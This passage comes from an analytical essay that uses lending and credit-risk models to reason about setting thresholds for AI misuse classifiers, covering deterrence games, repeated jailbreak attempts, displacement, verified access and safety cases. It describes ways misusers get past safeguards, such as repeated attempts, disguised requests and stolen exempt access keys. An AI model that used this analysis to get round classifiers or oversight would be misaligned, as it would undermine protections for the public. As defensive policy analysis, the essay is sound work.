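If the developer reviewed every account, nobody would misuse the model, so the developer would stop reviewing. Misuse would then be worthwhile, and the developer would have to start reviewing again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which the developer reviews at the rate that leaves potential misusers indifferent between misusing the model and not, and they misuse it at the rate that leaves the developer indifferent between reviewing and not.

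Skipping a review costs the developer an average of $2,000 times the misuse rate, which equals the $20 cost of a review when 1% of account holders misuse the model. A misuser breaks even on average when the developer reviews 25% of accounts, because a 75% chance of gaining $100 offsets a 25% chance of losing $300. The developer's payoffs therefore determine the misuse rate, and the misuser's payoffs determine the detection rate.

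The threshold formula gives the same 1% as its probability limit, because a needless review costs $20 and a missed misuser costs $1,980 more than a review. A developer using the formula compares the probability of misuse with this limit, whereas in the game misusers' choices push the misuse rate to it.

If the loss from being caught rises from $300 to $700, the review rate falls to 12.5% but the misuse rate stays at 1%. Tsebelis explains this with speeding fines. Higher fines reduce speeding at first, but then the police patrol less and drivers speed up again. He concludes that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the enforcers' payoffs. With the loss still at $300, halving the cost of a review to $10 would halve the misuse rate and leave the review rate at 25%.

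Tsebelis cites a 1978 review of crime research that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because the evidence could not rule out deterrence either. He also argues that the result holds even if players aren't clever, as long as they switch to whatever currently works better for them. But such players could easily overshoot, so one audit might find a misuse rate well above 1% and the next a rate well below it.

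### What a classifier adds

*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) adds an imperfect detector to a game like this one. Under its formulas, a classifier that flags 78% of misusers and 1% of other account holders would cut the misuse rate in the example from 1% to 0.013%. The developer would review about a third of flagged accounts and none of the unflagged ones.

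A weak classifier can increase misuse. If it flagged only 20% of misusers, the misuse rate would rise to 1.2%. The developer would review every flagged account, plus a few unflagged ones to bring the total detection rate up to 25%. It would review unflagged accounts only if 1% of them were misusing the model. Since the classifier has already flagged some of the misusers, the overall rate must be higher than 1%.

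The detection rate is 25% with either classifier, so the strong one helps by reducing how many people attempt misuse. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, likewise find that an intrusion detector benefits a firm through deterrence, and only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value that depends on what hackers stand to gain and lose. A firm that adjusts its detector to suit the hackers it faces never ends up worse off.

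### Misusers who do not calculate

These results assume that misusers know roughly how likely they are to be caught and act on it. Some evidently do, like the suspected Russian espionage group that kept testing its malware against security software. But another operator in Anthropic's September report, who ran a large credential-theft operation, left a server address and some of the operation's own credentials exposed. Anthropic also found both low-risk and high-risk users among 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Banned accounts probably overrepresent careless users, so they cannot show how many misusers are strategic.

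The game can include both strategic misusers and those who don't respond to the threshold. Suppose 0.4% of account holders will misuse the model whatever the developer does. The total is still 1%, and strategic misusers make up the other 0.6%. If the unresponsive group doubles to 0.8%, the strategic group shrinks to 0.2% and the total does not change. Once the unresponsive group passes 1%, the developer reviews every account and the strategic misusers stop. The misuse rate then rises and falls with the size of the unresponsive group, much as defaults do with the economy.

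The lending analogy therefore probably fits misuse by impulsive or poorly informed users quite well, but misuse by professional criminals badly.

### Committing to a policy first

The result also changes if the developer can commit to a review rate in advance. Suppose it announces it will review a random 26% of accounts, and everyone believes it. Misusing an account now loses the user $4 on average, so strategic users don't do it. The developer pays $5.20 per account for reviews and suffers no misuse from strategic users. In the original game, it expected to lose $20 per account.

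*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) uses the term "inspector leadership" for cases where the inspector commits to an inspection rate first. The rate is essentially the same as in the game without commitment, but the other side complies. Tsebelis thought moving first would make no difference, because police who saw that nobody was speeding would want to patrol less. That is a good objection if the police can change their minds, but the advantage of leadership comes from a commitment they can't reverse.

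A commitment to review is hard to keep because, once it works, almost every review finds nothing, and a manager who needs to save money will be tempted to cut reviews. An automated classifier helps, since it screens every request without anyone having to decide to. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu treat a detector's settings as a commitment because firms find them harder to change than their manual reviews. Still, Anthropic changed the safeguards on its Fable models several times in three months, so a threshold is not much of a commitment on its own.

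In von Stengel's model, an inspector has a limited number of inspections. The other side obeys while any remain and then violates at every opportunity. A review team with a monthly quota would have the same problem if misusers could tell when the quota had run out.

Strategic attackers can also aim to stay just under a fixed threshold. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) argue that the usual threshold, based on base rates and the harm from each type of error, is best only when no attacker is trying to avoid detection. They recommend choosing the threshold at random from a range, so attackers cannot be sure what will get through. In one of their theoretical examples, the best fixed threshold flags everything, while the best random mix reduces losses by about 22% and still removes the incentive to attack. For an AI developer,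 the drawback is that two harmless users could get different treatment for the same request.

### Repeated attempts

A block on its own may be almost no penalty for a misuser. In the game, someone who loses $0 when caught will keep trying unless detection is certain. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu make this zero-penalty assumption about firewalls, which block many hacking attempts without penalising anyone.

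If a classifier blocks a share b of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − bⁿ.

| Share of harmful requests blocked | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Making the classifier ten times better only offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. Limiting the number of attempts can help far more. If the developer closed an account after three blocks, a misuser facing a 99% block rate would have a 3% chance of succeeding before losing the account. But someone who could open 33 accounts would be back to a 63% chance. OpenAI stops an organisation's access if high-risk requests continue after a warning, and it tells developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts in their apps.

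Such a rule needs a time limit to be fair to harmless users. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who sends 3,000 requests a year has a 58% chance of being blocked at least three times that year, but only about a 0.2% chance of being blocked three times in the same week if false alarms are independent.

Real attempts are correlated. A classifier that blocks one request will usually block similar ones, so a hundred variations on one idea are much less likely to produce a success than a hundred different ideas. Misusers also differ in how often they succeed. Suppose 90% of them get past the classifier on 0.1% of attempts, and the other 10% on 9.1%. The overall block rate is still 99%, but the chance that a random misuser succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is about 19%, instead of the 63% it would be if every attempt had an independent 1% chance. Learning raises the chance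 of success, because people who see which requests fail can make better attempts later. The 63% figure therefore shows that misusers can have a high chance of eventual success despite a 99% block rate, but it is a poor forecast for any particular attacker.

### Applicants who respond to lenders

Lenders also face strategic opponents, such as application fraudsters, who borrow under a false or stolen identity with no intention of repaying. A fraud score, unlike a credit score, estimates the chance that an applicant is deceiving the lender. Fraud scoring is the closer analogy for misuse detection, because the fraudster already has a bad purpose when applying, can learn from a refusal and may return under another name. However, a victim of identity fraud will probably complain to the lender eventually, whereas a victim of AI misuse may not know which model the attacker used.

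Honest applicants also respond to scores. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts academic success. Parents who find out can fill an attic with unread books. In the paper's model, the decision-maker first publishes a rule, and applicants then change their details if they value acceptance more than the money or effort the change takes.

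Suppose a lender wants to accept people with true scores of 600 or more, and anyone can raise their score by up to 20 points without becoming a safer borrower. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 600, people with true scores from 580 to 599 will also get in. If it publishes 620 instead, only the people it wanted can qualify, but those with true scores from 600 to 619 have to spend money raising their scores to get in. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) examines this burden and warns that classifiers can become less fair when one group can manipulate its scores more easily than another.

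*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) notes that models of this kind usually assume that everyone wants to be accepted and that changing their details takes each person the same known amount of effort or money. These assumptions fit AI misuse poorly because a harmless user often doesn't know that a request looks suspicious, so won't adjust it. When a developer widens its safety margin to keep out people who disguise their requests, it therefore also blocks harmless users whose counterparts in the lending example would have paid to meet the threshold.

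Disguise can have drawbacks for misusers as well. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can make a message look safer by removing a link to malware, but the message then loses its purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little manipulation and they had only rough estimates of how hard it was. They also doubt that keeping the rules secret is a lasting defence, since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

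### Moving to a laxer lender or another model

An applicant whom one bank refuses can apply to another. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that use imperfect, independent tests. In the model, as the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test and the average creditworthiness of accepted applicants falls.

Suppose three lenders each refused 60% of future defaulters and 10% of good applicants, like the lender in the first example. If their tests were independent and refused applicants tried each in turn, 78% of future defaulters would get a loan somewhere, and the default rate among all borrowers would rise from 2.3% to 4.0%. Refused applicants are much riskier than average, so the banks in *Interbank Competition with Costly Screening* allow for the possibility that other banks have already rejected an applicant.

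An AI developer could face a similar influx when a competitor tightens its threshold. The developer's misuse rate would rise even though neither its safeguards nor the total number of misusers had changed. Misusers can also run an open-weight model themselves, an option that borrowers lack.

Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra (2002) observe in *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture* that hackers choose vulnerable targets instead of picking them at random. Misusers may choose models in the same way. This could be another reason Anthropic found so little misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, although Anthropic's report includes no test of this.

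Displacement can lead a developer to overestimate how much good a tighter threshold has done. Suppose tightening halves the number of harmful requests on its service from 100 to 50, but 40 of the missing 50 go to other models. The developer sees a 50% fall, but total attempts have fallen by only 10%. Tightening may still have reduced harm by more than 10% if the other models are less capable.

### When the misuse rate falls

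The threshold formula can allow for all this if the developer estimates how misuse will respond to a new threshold. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (van Binsbergen and Marx, 2007) argues that decision analysis can often handle strategic opponents as well as game theory can. It replies to *Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004), which found that firms usually do better if they use game theory to set fraud-detection software. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan accept that game theory requires estimates of what fraudsters gain and lose, which are harder to obtain than an estimate of the fraud rate.

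The CT0 classifier from the earlier example shows how much misusers' response can matter. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones at a threshold of 0.3, but only 50 at the tighter threshold of 0.2, because half the misusers leave. Tightening would cut misses from 11.1 to about 2.2, preventing 8.9 misses, while a developer that ignored the response would expect to prevent only 6.6. Tightening would also add about 95,000 false blocks, so it would be worthwhile if a miss were at least 10,700 times as bad as a false block. A developer that ignored the response would calculate that ratio as 14,400.

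The developer makes the larger mistake afterwards, when it measures 50 harmful requests per million and calculates from that rate that loosening the threshold would add only 3.3 misses. On that basis, it should loosen unless a miss is at least 28,800 times as bad as a false block. But if it loosens, the misusers return and misses rise by 8.9, nearly three times the increase it expected. The table shows what happens if it keeps recalculating from the latest misuse rate.

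| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | What the developer does | Better threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | Settles at 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 12,000 | Settles at 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 20,000 | Keeps switching between 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 35,000 | Settles at 0.2 | 0.2 |

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. It calls a prediction rule performatively stable if the rule is the best response to the conditions it creates. By this definition, neither threshold is stable when a miss is as bad as 20,000 false blocks. When a miss is as bad as 12,000, only the looser threshold is stable, although the tighter one would be better. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can reach a stable rule with close to the smallest possible loss, but only under certain conditions. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*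 (2025), their approach doesn't require a model of what people want, but assumes that people's behaviour changes smoothly. A developer could therefore use it without knowing misusers' motives, but would still need to know how strongly they respond.

A lender can loosen its cut-off with some confidence when a recession ends and defaults fall among all applicants, because the cut-off did not cause the recovery. If misuse falls after a developer tightens its threshold, the tightening may have caused the fall, so the fall is a weak reason to loosen the threshold again. Misuse may also have moved elsewhere or become harder to detect.

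A developer with several products could compare misuse across them. If misuse fell just as much on products whose thresholds had stayed the same, there may really be fewer misusers. If it fell only where the developer had tightened the threshold, deterrence or displacement is more likely, and a rise on the other products would suggest displacement.

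## What each error costs and how the costs change

The examples so far use an assumed ratio for how much worse a miss is than a false block, usually 10,000. A lender can estimate the equivalent ratio from its own accounts, but for an AI developer it is probably the least certain number in the threshold formula, and it can change suddenly when a new model comes out.

### What a bad loan costs

A lender's expected loss on a loan is

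expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Exposure at default is the amount a borrower owes when they default, and loss given default is the share of it the lender never recovers. Suppose a borrower defaults on a $200,000 mortgage. The lender sells the house for $190,000 and spends $20,000 on legal and selling costs, so it loses $30,000, a loss given default of 15%. In a recession, the same house might sell for 20% less, or $152,000. The loss is then $68,000, or 34%, because the lender bears the whole fall in price.

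Recessions therefore raise two of the three terms together. If the probability of default also doubles from 2% to 4%, the expected loss on the mortgage rises from $600 to $2,720. A lender that updated only the probability of default would expect to lose $1,200. Unsecured loans have a similar problem, since borrowers who have lost their jobs have little left to repay with. For this reason, the Basel rules require banks that estimate their own loss given default to use a figure that reflects a downturn.

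Even in a recession, the lender can't lose much more than the borrower owes. It can charge interest to cover the expected loss, take collateral to reduce it and hold capital against worse years. The losses usually show up in its accounts within a few years.

### Losses that fall on other people

Unlike a lender's loss, which is capped by the loan amount, the damage from misuse has no comparable cap. To show how bad a biological attack could be, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7–13 million excess deaths and cut economic output by $13.8 trillion. Almost all of a loss like that would fall on people with no connection to the developer.

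The average cost of a miss is very hard to estimate because hardly any misses lead to a catastrophe. Suppose 1 in a billion harmful biology requests that get through contributes to a $10 trillion pandemic. That alone makes the average miss cost $10,000. If the true figure is 1 in 10 billion, the average is $1,000. A developer could not tell from its records which figure is right, because in either case it would almost certainly have seen no pandemics. If a false block costs $1, it would be worth blocking requests with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful in the first case, and more than about 0.1% in the second.

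The limit also depends on whose losses the developer counts. If the average miss costs outsiders $10,000 and the developer $100 in lawsuits and lost business, a developer that counted only its own losses would block at a probability of about 1% instead of 0.01%. A bank that makes a bad loan, by contrast, loses its own money first. Bank failures can hurt outsiders too, which is one reason regulators make banks build up capital buffers.

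### A new model changes the cost of a miss

Anthropic has tried to measure how much more dangerous each model is. Its February report describes trials in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 42%, and those with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.

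If the harm from a miss were proportional to the gain over the internet-only group, a miss on Opus 4 would be about 2.2 times as bad as one on Sonnet 4. The developer should then block requests to Opus 4 at less than half the likelihood ratio it uses for Sonnet 4, even if the same people sent the same requests to both.

Harm probably isn't proportional to the score, though. Everyone in the Opus 4 trial made critical errors, so perhaps none of those plans would have worked. The harm from a miss could stay low over several generations of models and then jump when a model helps people avoid the last critical error. Anthropic finds it hard to say how much these results mean for a real project lasting months, partly because experts disagree about how much depends on hands-on skill.

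By June 2026, the concern extended beyond novices to groups with money and expertise. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Unlike lenders, who learn of a recession some time after it starts, developers choose their launch dates and can test a model's capabilities beforehand. They can therefore have a tighter threshold ready on the day a launch makes missed misuse more harmful.

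### When the same help is available elsewhere

A miss adds only the harm that the misuser could not have done otherwise, which is called its marginal harm. By contrast, a bank that lends to a defaulter loses the same $3,000 whether or not another bank would have made the loan.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale puts marginal harm at the centre. It grades ways of getting past a model's safeguards from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grade depends on four things:

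- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many kinds of target and task it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 overall, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it that month would have been serious. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would score 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

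If misusers can get the same help elsewhere 90% of the time, a miss that used to be as bad as 10,000 false blocks is now only as bad as 1,000, and the probability of misuse that justifies a block rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. But if 90% of wrongly blocked users can also switch easily to another tool, the average harm from a false block falls by 90% too, and the threshold returns to 0.01%. Other tools therefore justify a higher threshold only if misusers can switch to them more easily than legitimate users can. That may often be true in cybersecurity, where a criminal can run any open model while a company's security team has to use approved software.

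The marginal-harm argument is also dangerous when a whole industry relies on it. Suppose five developers all block a type of request. Once one allows it, the other four can each correctly say that allowing it too would add very little harm. Anthropic's February report therefore assesses both the risk its models add to that from other developers' models and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own.

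### What a false block costs

Legitimate biology often looks dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Anthropic accepts that, even after the August update, the remaining fallbacks make Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Yet the company had promoted Fable 5 partly as a tool for drug discovery, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

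Developers can easily see some of the harm from false blocks. Users complained, and The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* says over-blocking became "a running joke". The harm to third parties is harder to see and could be larger. Suppose a wrongly blocked security engineer loses ten minutes, worth $10. If 1 in 100,000 such blocks delays a fix long enough for a $5 million breach to happen, that adds an average of $50 per block, for a total of $60. A developer that counted only the lost time would block at a likelihood ratio six times too low.

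So rare disasters can account for most of the harm from both misses and wrongful blocks. They matter far more for misses in biology, where the worst case is a pandemic, than for misses in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the people a developer wrongly blocks may be the ones preventing the next attack.

### A third option

Falling back to a weaker model makes a false block less harmful, but the weaker model may still give a misuser some help. Suppose a fallback is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, and lets through 20% of the harm that a full answer would. A miss is again as bad as 10,000 refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average harm from each option, measured in these refusals.

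| Chance that the request is harmful | Answer | Fall back | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 10.00 | 2.10 | 1.00 |

If the developer can only answer or refuse, it should refuse when the probability of misuse is above about 0.01%. If it can also fall back, it should answer below about 0.00125%, fall back between there and 0.045%, and refuse above that. With the third option, it starts intervening at an eighth of the earlier probability but refuses fewer people outright.

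This is a version of Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and could pass doubtful ones to a person. In Chow's simplest case, both errors cost 1 and passing a character on costs d. The machine should decide only when its chance of being wrong is below d. If d is more than a half, it should never pass a character on, because even a coin toss is wrong only half the time.

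Fallback has a similar limit. It is worth using only if the share of a refusal's cost it still imposes on harmless users and the share of the harm it still lets through add up to less than 1. In the example, they add up to 0.3. If the weaker model gave misusers 95% as much help as the stronger one, they would add up to 1.05, and the developer would do better to answer with the stronger model or refuse.

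This calculation changes as models improve. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 at launch, but to the newer Opus 5 by August. A better fallback model inconveniences harmless users less, but it may also help misusers more. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in biology, so the change was probably good.

### Separate thresholds for verified users

Another option is to find out who is asking. Lenders set different cut-offs for groups of borrowers with different default rates, and verified-user programmes do much the same for groups of users with different misuse rates. Suppose a virology question has a likelihood ratio of 50. If 1 in 10,000 such questions from the public is harmful, this one has about a 0.5% chance of being harmful. If the figure among verified virologists is 1 in a million, the chance is about 0.005%. If the developer accepts at most a 0.01% chance of harm, it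 should block the question from the public and answer it for the virologists.

A false block also harms a virologist more than it harms a curious student, which is another reason to loosen the threshold. But a malicious virologist could do more with the answer, so a miss could also do more harm.

Several access programmes already exist. In February, Anthropic's exemptions from its blocking classifiers included up to 10,000 for one large life sciences company and a few hundred for other users. It also offered unrestricted models to US government users with security clearances. Its newer Life Sciences Verification Program loosens biology safeguards for professionals rather than removing them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company is setting up an access programme for Mythos-class models with the US government and has enrolled the first participants. Organisations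 can also apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity.

These programmes suit large institutions best. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company and can show that they have biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Independent researchers and small laboratories in poorer countries will probably have the most trouble qualifying, though nothing suggests that they misuse models more.

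The other objection is that misusers will pretend to be researchers. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of whom are misusers, and 10,000 users join its verified programme. If all 100 misusers apply and the checks stop 99 of them, the remaining one gives the programme a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000, the same as the whole service. The base rate would then not justify the programme's looser threshold. Checks that sound strict may achieve very little because the programme is much smaller than the service and very attractive to misusers.

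According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, one researcher reached Claude from an unsupported region through virtual infrastructure in the US. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Misusers can also steal access from someone who has passed the checks, so Anthropic pays firms to watch online markets for leaked access keys from exempt organisations. It also no longer exempts large organisations as a whole, only the employees who need an exemption.

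### Turning safeguards into an estimate of risk

A developer could estimate the total harm under each threshold rather than guess the harm from a single miss. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how this might work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a given level.

They start with a red team, which tries to get a model to answer a set of harmful requests and records how long it takes. If the developer tests account bans separately, it adds the time that a banned user would need to get a new account. Experts then estimate how many people a year will attempt an attack, how long they will keep trying, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success would do. The calculation resembles a lender's expected loss:

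risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

In this approach, safeguards work by wasting misusers' time. Suppose every attacker gives up after 150 days and, with an unrestricted model, would have a 3% chance of success by then. If getting round safeguards takes 50 of those days, they make only 100 days of progress and their chance falls to 1%. With 20 attempts a year and $5 billion of damage per success, the safeguards cut expected annual damage from $3 billion to $1 billion. If attackers would have a 0.2% chance without AI, $200 million of the remaining damage would be expected anyway, and the model adds $800 million.

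If tightening the threshold wastes enough extra time to lower the chance of success to 0.9%, it prevents $100 million of expected damage a year. If it also causes 50 million more false blocks, tightening is worthwhile as long as each false block costs less than $2.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what would happen if someone published a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, so a developer that can respond within one month is fast enough. This reasoning works for attacks that take months to prepare, but they leave attacks that take only days as an open problem.

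They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its weakest assumption may be that the number of attempts doesn't depend on the safeguards, because misusers who respond to a threshold would attempt more when it is loose. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says the number of people trying to get round safeguards will also grow after a model's launch. It suggests making cautious assumptions where the evidence is thin, but warns that too much caution could produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

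Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how wide the uncertainty is in practice. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog review, gives the report's estimates for a catastrophe from a new kind of biological weapon. The last row below is the product of these estimates.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A given group tries to develop the weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
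| Someone uses or accidentally releases it within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

The overall risk thezvi quotes is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce. If the damage were $13.8 trillion, the expected loss would be between $690 million and $276 billion per decade. A developer that based the cost of a miss on this range would have a 400-fold range of possible thresholds.

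The true range may be wider still. Thezvi thinks the estimates for attempts and for use are too low, given how many states have had weapons programmes and how often accidents happen. Thezvi also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps, which is the part a misuse classifier can change. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* argues that Anthropic's judgement of how much the AI helps may depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

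A risk estimate can also be wrong because some traffic never reaches the classifier. In February, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic biological and chemical risk as very low. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later raised that rating to low after discovering that its classifiers had not screened conversations on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that vetted them could not have kept out even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. A review found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic now thinks other gaps are more likely.

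Small gaps in a classifier's coverage matter most when the classifier is good. If it misses 1% of the harmful requests it screens, and another 1% of harmful requests bypass it, about 2% get through instead of 1%. Tightening the threshold could stop at most half of these, because the rest are never screened.

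## Fixed, tracking and stress-based thresholds compared

A developer that has estimated how much harm each type of error does still has to decide what to do when the base rate changes. Lending practice suggests three policies. A tracking policy resets the threshold whenever the developer's estimate of the misuse rate changes, as lenders do when they use point-in-time estimates. A fixed policy keeps one threshold based on the average misuse rate across calm periods and surges, as lenders do when they use through-the-cycle estimates. A stress-based policy also keeps one threshold, but sets it so that losses would stay tolerable in a surge the developer has specified in advance. It corresponds to the two-part limit that FICO recommends to lenders.

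### No cycle to average over

The fixed policy needs a long-run average misuse rate, which doesn't exist yet. Anthropic has run blocking classifiers for about a year and a half, well short of even the five-year minimum that the Basel rules set for banks. The US bank regulator FDIC (2024) warns that credit models may predict poorly in a recession if their data include only years of growth. A developer whose records contain no large surge has the same problem, and it has no earlier period comparable to the early 1990s from which to take data.

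A longer record might not help much, because misuse may follow a trend instead of a cycle. Default rates fall again after a recession, but each more capable model makes new kinds of misuse worth attempting, and nothing obvious brings the number of attempts back down. The misuse rate could still fall if ordinary use grows faster than misuse, but an average of past years is a poor forecast of a rate that trends in either direction.

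### Costs per million requests

A simple simulation compares the losses under each policy. Suppose a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests then catches 75% of harmful ones, close to the 78% reported for Anthropic's self-assessment method. As in the earlier example, the loss is 1 for a false block and 10,000 for a miss, and the share of harmful requests rises from 1 in 100,000 in calm periods to 1 in 10,000 in a surge.

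With these distributions, a score of x has a likelihood ratio of e^(3x − 4.5). Setting this equal to the likelihood ratio that the threshold formula requires gives

threshold = 1.5 + ln(required likelihood ratio) / 3

The required ratio is about 10 in calm periods and 1 in a surge, so the best thresholds are 2.27 and 1.50, respectively. At 2.27, the developer wrongly blocks about 11,700 harmless requests per million and misses 23% of harmful ones. That means 2.3 misses and a total cost of about 35,000 in calm periods, but 23 misses and a total cost of 244,000 in a surge. At 1.50, the developer wrongly blocks about 66,800 harmless requests per million but misses only 6.7% of harmful ones.

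The table compares the policies. The last column assumes that surges take up 20% of the time. The developer using the stress-based threshold has decided it can tolerate ten misses per million requests in a surge.

| Policy | Threshold | Cost in calm | Cost in a surge | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the calm threshold | 2.27 | 35,000 | 244,000 | 77,000 |
| Fixed, based on the average misuse rate | 1.92 | 41,000 | 168,000 | 67,000 |
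| Stress-based | 1.72 | 53,000 | 143,000 | 71,000 |
| Always use the surge threshold | 1.50 | 73,000 | 134,000 | 86,000 |
| Perfect tracking | 2.27, then 1.50 | 35,000 | 134,000 | 55,000 |

Compared with always using the calm threshold, always using the surge threshold costs about 38,600 more per million requests in calm periods and 110,000 less in surges, so it is the better of the two once surges fill more than 26% of the time. A developer can instead base a fixed threshold on the average misuse rate. This always has the lowest average cost of any fixed threshold, because with a fixed threshold the average cost depends only on the average misuse rate.

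That advantage disappears if the average is out of date. Suppose the misuse rate rises tenfold in both calm periods and surges, and the developer keeps its threshold at 1.92. Its average cost would be about 422,000 per million requests, roughly twice the 215,000 under the best fixed threshold for the new conditions.

The stress-based threshold costs only about 6% more than the fixed one in the table, and the developer can set it without knowing how often surges happen. But whether it costs less than the calm threshold depends on how often they do. If surges took up only 5% of the time, the stress-based threshold would cost about 57,000 on average, compared with 45,000 for the calm threshold. It costs less once surges take up about 15% of the time.

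The developer also has to specify the right surge. FICO could use the default rates of 2007–09, but a developer would have to invent its surge or extrapolate from red-teaming and reported attacks. The new attacks might also be harder for the classifier to recognise. If they scored 2 on average instead of 3, the stress-based threshold would miss 39 of them per million requests instead of ten. Keeping misses to ten would require blocking about 24% of harmless requests, which hardly any developer would accept.

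A better classifier would help more than any of these policies. If the average scores were 4 standard deviations apart instead of 3, a developer that always used the best threshold for calm periods would have an average loss of about 27,000, half that of perfect tracking with the original classifier.

### Tracking late or with the wrong estimate

Perfect tracking is impossible because the developer has to notice a surge before it can respond. Suppose one ten-week surge occurs in every 50 weeks, and the developer learns of each change some weeks late. It then uses the calm threshold for the first weeks of the surge and the surge threshold for the first weeks of the next calm period. Each week of delay adds about 3,000 to the average cost per million requests.

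With a four-week delay, tracking costs the same as the fixed threshold of 1.92. With a ten-week delay, the developer tightens just as the surge ends, and its average cost is 84,000, more than if it had kept the calm threshold throughout. A developer that relies on outside reports could realistically face a delay that long. For example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a report in late November 2026 that dated the rise in attacks to September.

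Short surges leave much less time to adjust the threshold. If the same ten weeks came as five two-week surges, tracking would beat the fixed threshold only if the delay were under six days. This supports FDIC advice that a small shift in borrowers' behaviour may not justify a new policy if it will probably be brief. But a developer has less reason than a lender to ignore a large, brief surge, because one successful attack could do lasting damage, while the loans from one bad fortnight are a tiny part of a lender's portfolio.

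Wrong estimates of the misuse rate do less harm than long delays. If the developer reacts at once but always overestimates the rate by a factor of three, the cost of tracking is about 66,000; if it always underestimates the rate by the same factor, the cost is 64,000. Either error removes most of tracking's advantage over a fixed threshold based on an accurate estimate. But a fixed threshold also needs an estimate, and the same errors would raise its cost to about 78,000–81,000.

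The estimates could easily be that bad. At the calm threshold, the surge raises the number of flags per million requests only from roughly 11,690 to 11,755. A slight change in the false-positive rate would hide this increase, as it would with the prevalence estimators described earlier. A developer that wants to track the misuse rate therefore needs frequent audits or a more sensitive signal than the total number of flags.

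### Blocking defenders during a wave of attacks

The simulation treats every false block as equally harmful, but in a surge some do much more harm. When many lenders tighten credit in a recession, careful businesses can lose it when they need it to survive. Tightening the classifier's threshold during a wave of cyberattacks could similarly block the people responding to them, because their requests contain the attackers' commands and code.

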